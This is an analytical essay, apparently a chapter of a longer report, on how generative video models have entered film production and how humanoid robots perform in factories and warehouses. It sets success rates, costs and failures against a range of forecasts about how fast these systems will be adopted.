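The four explanations lead people to different answers on four questions. The first is whether a system can learn expert judgement from data even when nobody can easily score the result. Film production and professional office work are the closest tests. The second is how long it takes a system to go from usually right to dependable. Robots and driverless cars are the most relevant cases, since a failure can break something or hurt someone. The third is whether adoption follows once a system works. Medicine has had accurate systems for years, so hospitals offer some evidence. The fourth is whether past delays predict present ones. Machine translation and driverless cars both have a long record of forecasts to compare with what happened, though the forecasters were not working with today's general models.

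## Film production: generated clips and finished films

Film-making depends on judgement that nobody can score automatically, so it is a hard test of whether a model can learn that judgement from data. One of the most famous AI demonstrations was also in this field. On 15 February 2024 OpenAI published clips from Sora, a model that turned written descriptions into videos of up to a minute, and Fortune (2024) expected changes "almost certain to roil" the entertainment industry. Twenty-six months later OpenAI closed the Sora app, the best-known product of this kind. The technique still spread, and Netflix used generative AI on about 300 titles in roughly the first half of 2026.

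### How a video model makes a clip

Sora was a *diffusion model*, a neural network trained to remove random noise that engineers had added to a great many captioned videos. To make a new clip, it started from pure noise and removed it step by step, while the *prompt*, the user's written description, steered each step towards videos with similar captions. Sora processed many frames together, so a dog that walked behind a lamp post came out the other side as the same dog. fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), an account of early work with the model, explains that Sora had learned that bananas are yellow and bent with dark ends, and that it produced a slightly different banana every time because it had no library of pictures to copy from.

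A prompt determines only a little of what appears on the screen, and random noise determines the rest. "A man in a grey jacket crosses a kitchen" fits millions of possible clips, with different men and different kitchens. In April 2024, Sora had no way to keep the man the same from one clip to the next, and repeating the prompt gave a different result. That is a serious problem for a film, because a scene usually consists of many shots, each a few seconds long, that have to match. On an ordinary set, a script supervisor takes notes so that a glass is as full in the close-up as in the wide shot.

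Generated clips are difficult to revise. If a director wants to change only a character's jacket, a new prompt may also change the kitchen in the background. Effects artists normally avoid this by keeping the parts of a shot in separate layers, with mattes (masks that mark the edges of objects) and depth maps (which record how far away everything is). Sora supplied only flat video, without any of these.

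Camera movement posed a different problem. A digital photograph usually carries a record of the lens and aperture that a model can learn from, but film footage carries no label for a *pan*, in which the camera turns to follow the action. A model can therefore train on thousands of pans without connecting them to the word. Patrick Cederberg, one of the first film-makers to use Sora, said that even on a film set, nine people would describe the same shot in nine ways.

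### The making of *Air Head*

Cederberg worked on *Air Head*, a film of about 90 seconds about a man named Sonny who has a yellow balloon for a head. Three members of Shy Kids, a Toronto production company, made it in one and a half to two weeks. Sora generated every image, but the team did a lot of work afterwards.

The team described Sonny's clothes and balloon at length in every prompt, because nothing else kept them the same from clip to clip. The balloon still came out in other colours, with a face on it, or with a string hanging down Sonny's shirt. The team isolated it in the footage, recoloured it and painted out the faces. Many clips came out in slow motion for no known reason, so the team sped them up. The team generated every clip at low resolution to save time, enlarged it with another program, and added grain and flicker to make the shots match.

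One shot was meant to move up from Sonny's jeans to his balloon head. Sora always kept the balloon in the frame, so the team generated a tall clip and moved a cropped window up it. Cederberg estimated that asking for a camera pan worked about six times in ten. He said that OpenAI's researchers "hadn't really been thinking like filmmakers" before they showed the tool to artists. According to fxguide, Shy Kids were almost shocked at how surprised the researchers were by the request for camera control.

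Any camera operator could have told the researchers about pans. This is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but haven't. Asking the operators and labeling the footage would be an easy remedy. Runway, a rival company, already offered better camera controls than OpenAI did. The model had also picked up some of the craft without help. Adding "35 mm film" to a prompt made the clips look more consistent, and asking for "key lighting" produced something close to what the team wanted.

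Shy Kids had a script but cut the film like a documentary, finding the story in whatever footage they had. When the filmmakers judged that the pacing needed another beat, Cederberg wrote a line, recorded it in Sonny's voice, and used Sora to generate more clips to go with it.

Cederberg's figures for wasted footage are inconsistent. He guessed that the ratio of generated to finished footage was 300 to 1, but also spoke of "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds. At 300 to 1, 90 seconds of film would require seven and a half hours of footage, or 1,350 to 2,700 clips. Even 900 clips of 20 seconds each would give a ratio of only 200 to 1. He warned that his maths was bad, and a ratio below 200 to 1 seems more likely.

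### Five renders for every second

Video models improved greatly in the next two years. In September 2026 the actor and director David Bianchi described a video by his company, Exertion Films, that runs 3 minutes 38 seconds. A team of four spent more than 200 hours on it and generated 1,200 clips for about $2,500. Bianchi estimated that a conventional production would have cost $1.5–2 million (Seitz, 2026, *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*).

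At $50 an hour, the team's 200 hours of work would add $10,000 and bring the total to $12,500, still less than 1% of the conventional budget. But that budget is Bianchi's own figure, and a small company would probably never have spent that much on a clip of under four minutes. As with Sumner's rewrite of Bun, the realistic alternative was not to do the project.

Film-makers are not clearly using fewer renders than before. Exertion's team made about 5.5 for each finished second, and Shy Kids made 5.6 if Cederberg's "hundreds" meant 500. The models may still have improved, since film-makers may now try harder shots and reject more of the results. But people still spend their time choosing among renders, and the Exertion team put in about 55 minutes of work for each finished second.

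Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone, using 3,229 generations in 242 hours, or one every four or five minutes (Dean, 2026, *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*). Checking a clip takes seconds, but a film-maker who can't repair a nearly perfect clip has to throw it away and try again.

Suppose a video generator gets a shot's camera pan right 60% of the time, the costume right 50% of the time, and a convincing gesture 20% of the time. If these are independent, all three will be right in 6% of clips, and the film-maker will need about 17 attempts on average. She would need far fewer if the tool let her keep a good pan while she retried the gesture.

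### From one title to 300

Studios have mostly used generative AI on footage they already had. The Argentinian science-fiction series *El Eternauta* was Netflix's first title to use it, for a scene of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production* reports that the makers had ten days left and had already committed their budget. Kevin Baillie of Eyeline, Netflix's effects studio, said traditional effects would have cost about ten times as much. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the work went ten times faster.

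Both men work for Netflix, and they compared the result with an estimate rather than a second version of the scene. A collapsing building is also a relatively easy subject, because few viewers know exactly how one falls and it has no face to keep consistent. Still, the scene shows that generative AI was good enough in 2025 for a finished shot in a big series when effects artists ran it.

Eyeline used commercial models for that work. Baillie compared them to groceries that anyone can buy, and said his team's advantage was its workflow for combining them, which it had refined over a couple of years. That fits the organisational view, but the use of generative AI has since spread very fast. Lang's *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (2026) reports that by July Netflix had used it on around 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production. KYMA's *Netflix says about 300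 films have utilized AI* (2026) lists a documentary series and an Indian boxing film among them.

The count measures how many Netflix titles use the tools, but not how much each title uses them. A title with one altered background presumably counts the same as one with a hundred generated shots.

### Water that breaks the laws of physics

Mohsen Mousavi, a vice-president at Eyeline who worked on the end of *Game of Thrones*, described what generative models can't do in an October 2026 talk in Turin titled *Artists in the Loop*. According to a summary on the Russian film site Фильм Про, *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, he said the models could get 60–70% of the way, but that the last 30% was what counted in film. That last part includes keeping faces stable from frame to frame, reaching the resolution a cinema needs, and giving the director full control.

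That percentage is not the share of time saved. If the last third of the work on a shot used to take two-thirds of the hours, a model that does everything else saves only one-third of the hours.

Eyeline films actors, often on sparse sets with flat lighting, rather than generating whole scenes from a prompt. It then changes the location, lighting, crowd or even camera position while keeping the performance. For *Brazil '70*, a series about the 1970 football World Cup, it filled stadiums with emotional crowds by combining real footage, conventional computer graphics and generative AI. Mousavi thought this would have been extremely difficult with traditional methods on the same budget.

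The models still produced water unpredictably, and realism wasn't enough, because effects artists often need to "break" the physics of a liquid to get the effect they want. A wave may have to rise half a second early so that the audience sees the hero's face before it hits him. A model trained on real waves learns how water normally behaves, which is less useful for shots like this. Eyeline is working on controls for the thickness, speed and foam of generated water at chosen moments.

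OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) advertised the new model as more physically accurate and more controllable, and described simulating the world as a route to AI that understands it. That aim differs from film-makers' aims. Physical accuracy matters most to someone training a robot, but film-makers need it as a starting point they can depart from, and they judge any departure from it by whether the scene works.

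Studios could try to teach a model their craft from their own archives. In September 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a model on its library of more than 20,000 films and television programmes. A year later TheWrap reported that the library was too small and that rights were also a problem. Size may not be the library's only limitation, because it contains finished films but not the takes the director rejected or the reasons for rejecting them, which would show much of the director's judgement. Eyeline now builds its own models and has set up an array of 40 cinema cameras to supply them with data that an archive lacks.

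### David Fincher's takes

David Fincher, who directed *Zodiac* and *The Social Network*, is known for asking actors to repeat a scene dozens of times. His film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, starring Brad Pitt, is the best-known case so far of a major director using AI on actors' performances.

An actor may look best in one take and speak a line best in another. Directors used to choose between them or bring the actor back to rerecord the line. Fincher instead had AI combine the face from one take with the voice from another and adjust the lips to match. Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме* reports that the actors needed only four or five days of extra recording and about 5% of the film needed the traditional method. Fincher admitted a few shots were still imperfect and expected to fix them.

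Fincher wants to go further while keeping the crew, sets, costumes and lighting. Actors would do a scene 20 to 25 times instead of 50, and AI would correct the focus, remove a hair from in front of an eye, or make a close-up from a wider shot. In *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*, Welch (2026) quotes him giving a lower figure of 15 takes.

Fincher's dozens of takes are less wasteful than Exertion's 1,200 renders because he can tell an actor what to change between takes, and she keeps everything else she has learned about the scene. A new render from the same prompt starts again from noise. This is Patel's complaint about models that don't learn on the job, but better editing controls would solve much of the problem without any learning, as Lambert would expect.

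Viewers at early screenings were not impressed. Patrick Tomasso, a film-maker and critic, called the film's AI use some of the most blatant he had seen from a studio. His complaints, listed in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026), include faces that change mid-scene, odd physics and garbled fine lines. Others pointed to a trailer shot of two people riding a wagon backwards, apparently holding the reins of horses behind them.

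These are viewers' inferences, and some of the oddities may have other causes. But Fincher has a reputation for correcting flaws that nobody else would notice, and even he admits that some shots fell short. If his team let visible faults through, film-makers with less time and money will probably let more through. That would support the reliability view, since an audience that notices one changing face may start to look for others.

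Netflix's Ted Sarandos defends the film by claiming that AI only reduced menial technical labour and left the creative work to people (Bryant, 2026, *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher’s ‘Cliff Booth’ Possible*). Joining the face from one take to the voice from another goes beyond menial labour, but Fincher decided which face and voice to use.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI released Sora ten months after demonstrating it. By then competitors had their own products, and VentureBeat describes the reception as mixed. In September 2025 the company tried again with Sora 2 and an app that let people put themselves into short videos. The app topped Apple's app chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company.

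Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March, and the Disney deal ended before any money had changed hands. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the app's last day and 24 September as the end of outside developers' access. The research team turned to simulating the physical world for robotics.

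Generating video used a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for coding and business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article in the newsletter The Batch that draws on the Wall Street Journal, puts Sora's losses at about $1 million a day. Daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts the cost at $15 million a day, at about $1.30 for each ten-second clip. The smaller figure is more plausible, because $15 million would mean 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 for every user at the peak, when the free allowance was about five.

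The Decoder thinks weak demand was most likely the deciding factor, since OpenAI probably wouldn't have closed an app that was growing fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said at the launch that the company would close the app if users weren't satisfied. By the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro also ranked only 19th on a leaderboard of video models, behind models from Google, ByteDance and others.

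None of this is much evidence about film crews, because most of the users who gave up Sora had used it to make short clips to share, not for professional work. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, left OpenAI in April and is now pursuing the professional market. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported in September 2026 that he had started a company with Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, to train video models and win over film-makers. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, adds that the start-up was negotiating to take over Sora, adapt it for professional use and give OpenAI shares in return. The two companies had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, which it would need for full control.

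This looks like an attempt to supply what *Air Head* lacked, by putting someone who knows what film-makers want in the same company as the people who train the model. It could fail, as did Katzenberg's short-video service Quibi, which closed in 2020, within months of its launch.

### Cost, rights, unions and audiences

Weak control is not the only possible reason why AI has entered films a shot at a time.

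Computing cost explains the end of a free app better than it explains what studios do. Each render cost Exertion about $2, which is trivial beside the team's wages and would also be minor for a studio that pays effects artists.

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to make them its author. A studio might therefore be unable to stop others from copying a film it generated entirely from prompts. Distributors also want a record of who owns each part of a film, and errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement. The industry adviser Sten-Kristian Saluveer predicts that these ownership records will become mandatory for international distribution, according to Cineuropa. Netflix issued its own rules on generative AI in August 2025, covering data, creative output, performers and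 ethics.

Precautions over rights can also interfere with filmmaking. Sora refused Cederberg's request for an "Aronofsky type shot", after the director Darren Aronofsky, and also rejected "Hitchcock zoom", an ordinary technical term for a camera move.

The union contracts that ended Hollywood's 2023 strikes prevent studios from treating AI as a writer and require an actor's consent and payment for a digital replica. These terms make it harder to replace performers, but studios can still use AI to alter a street or a sky. Netflix went from using AI in one title to about 300 in little more than a year while the contracts were in force, so unions don't seem to have slowed the use of AI in effects work much.

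Audience distaste is harder to measure. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* names three other Netflix films that faced similar accusations, and Landymore points to the box-office failure of China's first cinema film made entirely with AI. But the people who complain online care a lot about film, and a bad film can fail whether or not AI made it. Hundreds of Netflix titles have drawn no comparable protest, perhaps because nobody noticed any use of AI in them.

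Small independent productions help to separate problems of control and selection from legal and labour questions. Bianchi and Mendiboure needed no studio lawyer's approval, and their computing was cheap, but they still had to generate thousands of clips and spend hundreds of hours on a few minutes of film. In September 2026 the makers of an 11-minute animated *Don Quixote* also ran into serious creative limits, according to Dean (2026) in *Making an 11-minute animated short using AI exposed serious creative limits*. So control and selection would remain a bottleneck even if the legal and labour questions went away. Rights probably explain more about why studios prefer to alter their own footage, since they clearly own the result.

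### Could cheap AI films bypass the studios?

Some people think that perhaps none of the studios' objections will matter in the end. They expect cheap AI films to find online audiences that no studio would serve, even if the films don't match Fincher's.

The case depends on how few viewers a cheap film needs to break even. Suppose online video earns its maker $5 per 1,000 views. A clip that costs $12,500, like Exertion's with wages included, would break even at 2.5 million views. One that costs $1.5 million would need 300 million. A film-maker could fail with ten cheap films and still come out ahead if the next one did well. At the conference where he spoke, Bianchi and the heads of two online video companies argued that studios "can't look away" from hits on YouTube.

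Evidence that AI video attracts audiences is mixed so far, and evidence that it earns revenue is thin. Millions of people tried AI video through Sora's app, but many soon stopped. Sacra notes that people mostly watched AI clips on Instagram and TikTok, which already had the viewers, so any money may go more to those platforms than to film-makers. If anyone can make a film for $12,500, many people will, and their films will compete for the same hours of viewing. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern with new apps.

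Studios can cut their costs too. Baillie expects generative AI to help most in regional markets with small budgets, such as the one that produced *El Eternauta*. Netflix already has the subscribers. Sarandos says there is "a way bigger business in better movies" than in cheaper ones. He heads a company that can afford both, which may influence his view, but if he is right, cheap films will do best when they are also good.

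Most people who have made AI films worth discussing were already film-makers. Shy Kids had been long-listed for the Oscars before *Air Head*. Bianchi says that taste can't be replaced. As a director he has an interest in saying so, but his team's 200 hours support the claim. Mendiboure had the idea for *Catacombs* for ten years but no way to film it, and he still thinks the script is the most important part of making a film, with or without AI.

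## Robots: from staged tasks to working shifts

A robot on a production line gets one attempt at each part, and somebody has to deal with whatever it drops, whereas a film-maker can discard a bad AI-generated clip and make another. In 2024 BMW, Mercedes-Benz and the warehouse operator GXO each began working with a maker of *humanoid* (human-shaped) robots. Late in 2026 all three were still testing the robots, although the one at Mercedes-Benz completed its task 96% of the time.

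### Why laundry is harder than arithmetic

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests fairly easily, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is *Moravec's paradox*. His explanation was that sensing and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over very little time, so abstract thought feels difficult to people only because it is new to them. Ma writes in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* that reasoning takes little computing, while basic sensing and movement take a great deal.

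Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how far the pattern still holds. The company gave general models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

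The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

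The models reached the goal without disturbing a package in every navigation episode, although Moravec would have counted walking among the hard skills. Contact with objects now seems harder than movement, especially when the objects bend, slip or jam. Real kitchens are also harder to work in than simulated ones. A perfect score on ten episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

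Contact is difficult for robots partly because people have put billions of photographs and videos online but almost no recordings of force. Touch is also harder to record than video. A camera can film a kitchen from across the room, but a touch sensor has to sit between the hand and the object, where it wears out, and it measures only that particular hand's contact with the object. Nor can people easily describe the force they use. Someone fitting a key into a lock feels it catch and turns it slightly, but could not say how hard they pressed. Collins would call this somatic tacit knowledge.

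Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for a model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. An Apollo humanoid running the model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. The two tasks look much alike on video, but screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the bulb has to meet the thread at the right angle, which people check by feel.

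### How a robot learns a task

Many current robots run on *vision-language-action models*. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction, produces a short sequence of movements, and then repeats the process with new images. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures, so it can recognise a mug, and then train it on examples of movement.

The most direct training examples come from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control. An interviewee in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that somebody does this hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. The recordings contain exactly the commands the robot needs, but an hour of work yields at most an hour of data.

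Video of people at work is far more plentiful, but it shows human hands instead of the robot's and doesn't record commands or forces. Simulation can supply practice as fast as computers can run it. This has worked well for walking, but simulated cloth and grease don't behave quite like real ones. Google DeepMind now uses a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to narrow that difference. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Argon builds a simulated copy of a real scene from images and generates thousands of varied exercises in it.

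Robots that learn only from demonstrations have trouble recovering from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators seldom make any. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the robot is in a position that nobody demonstrated, and its next movement is likely to be worse. Practice with corrections is meant to fix this. The robot attempts the task, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and engineers train the model on the person's corrections and on whether the attempt succeeded.

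Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, used this method for its π*0.6 model in November 2025. The model made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and succeeded around 90% of the time on most of these tasks. It worked about twice as fast as a version that had learned from demonstrations alone. One robot made coffee for a whole day. The company picked the tasks and ran the tests itself, but the results are good evidence that practice makes a robot more dependable, at least on one task at a time.

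### The dispute over data

In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" between the text used to train large language models and the data available to train robots. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 100,000 years to read that text, or about 12.6 trillion words. Ten thousand teleoperated robots working round the clock would need ten years to record 100,000 years of movement.

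Goldberg doubts that video or simulation can fill the gap for work with the hands. He wants engineers to use older methods, such as geometry, physics and hand-written control software, to make robots good enough to sell, and then learn from the data those robots collect at work. His examples are Waymo's cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

Comparing training data in years is imprecise, because a year of reading and a year of moving don't contain the same amount of information. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. By that measure, there is already enough video to train robots, but a four-year-old has also spent those years grabbing things, and video doesn't provide that experience.

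Rodney Brooks, whose company sells wheeled warehouse robots, thinks robots lack the right kind of data, however much they have. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he criticised companies such as Tesla and Figure for planning to teach humanoids from video of people working. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks described an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to light a match, despite being able to see well. He argued that engineers had worked out how to capture sound and images before machines learned to recognise them, but nobody had done the same for touch.

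Other researchers expect more data and larger models to be enough. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel in September 2025 that five years was a reasonable middle estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself. Two months later, the start-up Generalist AI announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of real object handling. The company found that more of this training predictably improved performance on new tasks, as more text does for language models.

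Those 270,000 hours equal about 31 years. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that pace it would need about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years. If robots like these become dexterous within a few years anyway, that figure was the wrong target.

### Results since the dispute

The evidence since 2025 has gone against parts of Brooks's argument. One roboticist designed a set of tests for humanoids to be beyond existing methods, and he thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations. He told Scientific American that he "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". Cameras may be enough because they can capture some effects of force, such as a knife bending.

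General models then did surprisingly well without special robot training. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was astonishingly good, according to Kai Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In a demonstration like this, the four earlier attempts don't count against the result. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more informative figures. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

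Astra chose where the arm's hand should go, and ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. When it controlled a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow and lasted five seconds. Anthropic also found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the pauses between commands to slow reasoning and internet delays.

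Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks, ranks two language models above every system designed for robots. Brooks's earlier remark about such models, which the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes from an article by Samuel Greengard, now looks too strong: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

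XDOF, a robot infrastructure supplier, runs one of the stricter physical tests. Two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each, while people record every missed grasp and collision. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials.

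At that rate of improvement, XDOF expects its test to become too easy soon. But a factory needs one task done almost every time. A system that succeeds at 41% of a varied list of tasks may still be years from that, or only weeks if the company trains it on that one task.

### Forty brackets in every thousand

The best evidence for the shorter estimate comes from Mercedes-Benz. On 10 November 2026 Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model. DeepMind had tested it on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, and 智东西 lists some of the gains over an earlier model:

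| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

DeepMind then worked with Mercedes and Apptronik, the Texas company that makes the Apollo robot, on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the robot's job, called *kitting*, which was to take loose metal brackets from a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the sequence while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said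 that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

Reaching 96% in a few weeks is quick, but DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% means 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 80% and 99.9%. If it means 960 in 1,000, the range narrows to about 95–97%.

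If 96% is the true success rate for each pick, the robot would fail 40 times in every 1,000 picks. At one pick every ten seconds, it would fail about once every four minutes, or about 115 times in an eight-hour shift. If each car needs five brackets, nearly one car in five would have at least one failed pick.

The cost of those failures depends on where they happen. A person who picks a bracket every five seconds would need 83 minutes for the 1,000, which costs about $55 at $40 an hour. If the robot works well ahead of the line and someone can fix each failure in 30 seconds, the 40 failures take 20 minutes of labor, or $13. The robot then saves $42 before the cost of buying and running it, and perfect reliability would save only another $13.

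A failure costs far more if it stops the line. Siemens estimated in 2024 that an hour of unplanned downtime costs a large car plant about $2.3 million. At that rate, a 30-second stop would cost about $19,000, which is what the robot saves in labour on about 350,000 picks. Plants can make up some lost output later, so short stops probably cost much less than this average. But even at a hundredth of that rate, 40 stops would cost about $7,700, compared with a labour saving of $55.

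This may be why car makers have given humanoids so much work preparing parts for the assembly line. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that BMW uses them to move parts from containers into trolleys and that Hyundai plans to use its robots to organise parts for human assemblers.

Interventions also take up people's time, which a success rate doesn't measure, because somebody has to stay near the robot. Greengard's article describes Japanese care homes where staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients. This increased their workload, and they typically stopped using the robots within days.

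### Shifts worked so far

Figure, a Californian company, has published the most detailed account of a humanoid robot at work. In November 2025 it reported on 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its robots lifted sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a welding fixture. The robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, or about 125 ten-hour shifts, loading more than 90,000 parts and contributing to more than 30,000 cars.

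BMW allowed 84 seconds for each cycle of three parts. At that pace the robots could have loaded 90,000 parts in 700 hours, so they spent much of the time working more slowly or waiting for the line. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly and to need no human intervention in a shift. The targets don't quite fit together, because a ten-hour shift at full pace involves nearly 1,300 parts, and at a 1% error rate the robot would have to fix about 13 misplaced parts without help. Figure did not report how often people stepped in.

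In August 2026, more than two and a half years after the two companies agreed to work together, BMW's logistics vice-president Ulrich Wieland said the humanoids were "still slower than humans" but developing quickly.

Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids began carrying plastic crates for GXO at a warehouse in Georgia in June 2024, and had moved 100,000 by November 2025. GXO pays for the work, so this is production use. But the total averages only about 270 crates per weekday, which one person moving a crate a minute could finish in under five hours.

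GXO has since agreed to test Apptronik's Apollo on more varied warehouse work. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that trials will start in 2027, with the first deployment late that year. The rollout could reach 1,000 robots over four years, but only if they meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. Volvo has begun training Hexagon humanoids at its Ghent plant and wants them working in production by mid-2027, according to *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (Guyot, 2026).

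If these plans hold, GXO will have taken more than three years to go from its first work with Apptronik to a first deployment. General models may make the next deployment faster because they reduce the time it takes to teach a new task. They help less with worn parts or with the months of operation a firm needs to find rare failures. Apptronik is trying to do more of that work before customers see the robot. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* that the company has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to collect real-world training data.

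### Three factories that left people out

Manufacturers have overestimated robots before. Roger Smith, who ran General Motors from 1981 to 1990, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and automation, partly to catch up with Japanese rivals. His showpiece, a Cadillac plant on the edge of Detroit, opened in 1985 with more than 200 robots. Some sprayed paint on each other instead of the cars, and others fitted bumpers meant for a different model.

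An assembly worker who receives the wrong bumper notices and puts it aside. Workers had always corrected for such small faults, including doors that hung low and bodies that arrived out of order, and GM's plan included no other way to correct them. But GM had also launched a new building, new machines and new models at once, and equipment from different suppliers could not exchange data.

In 1984 GM reopened a closed plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota, rehiring most of the old workforce and using fairly ordinary machinery. Under Toyota's system, managers recorded and used what workers noticed. Workers could stop the line when they saw a fault, and they wrote and improved the instructions for their own jobs. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos reported that Fremont needed 19 hours to assemble a car and had 45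 defects per 100 cars, compared with 31 hours and 135 defects at a traditional GM plant in Massachusetts.

Tesla bought the Fremont plant in 2010 and later tried to automate much more of it for the Model 3. Elon Musk had promised 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla built only about 2,400 in the whole last quarter of that year. One robot was meant to lay a fibreglass mat on top of the battery pack. It kept failing to pick up the mat or putting it in the wrong place, because robots handle soft, shapeless materials badly.

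Musk later said the battery team told him the mat reduced noise, while the noise team told him it was for fire protection. Tesla recorded the sound in cars with and without the mat, could hear no difference, and removed it. In this case the missing knowledge was about the product, and engineers had spent months automating an unnecessary step.

Tesla reached 5,000 cars in a week in June 2018, after removing some of the robots and conveyors and adding a mostly manual assembly line in a tent. "Humans are underrated", Musk wrote that April. Automation at Fremont partly caused the delay, but Tesla also had serious trouble making battery modules in Nevada, where it blamed a contractor and had to redo much of the work.

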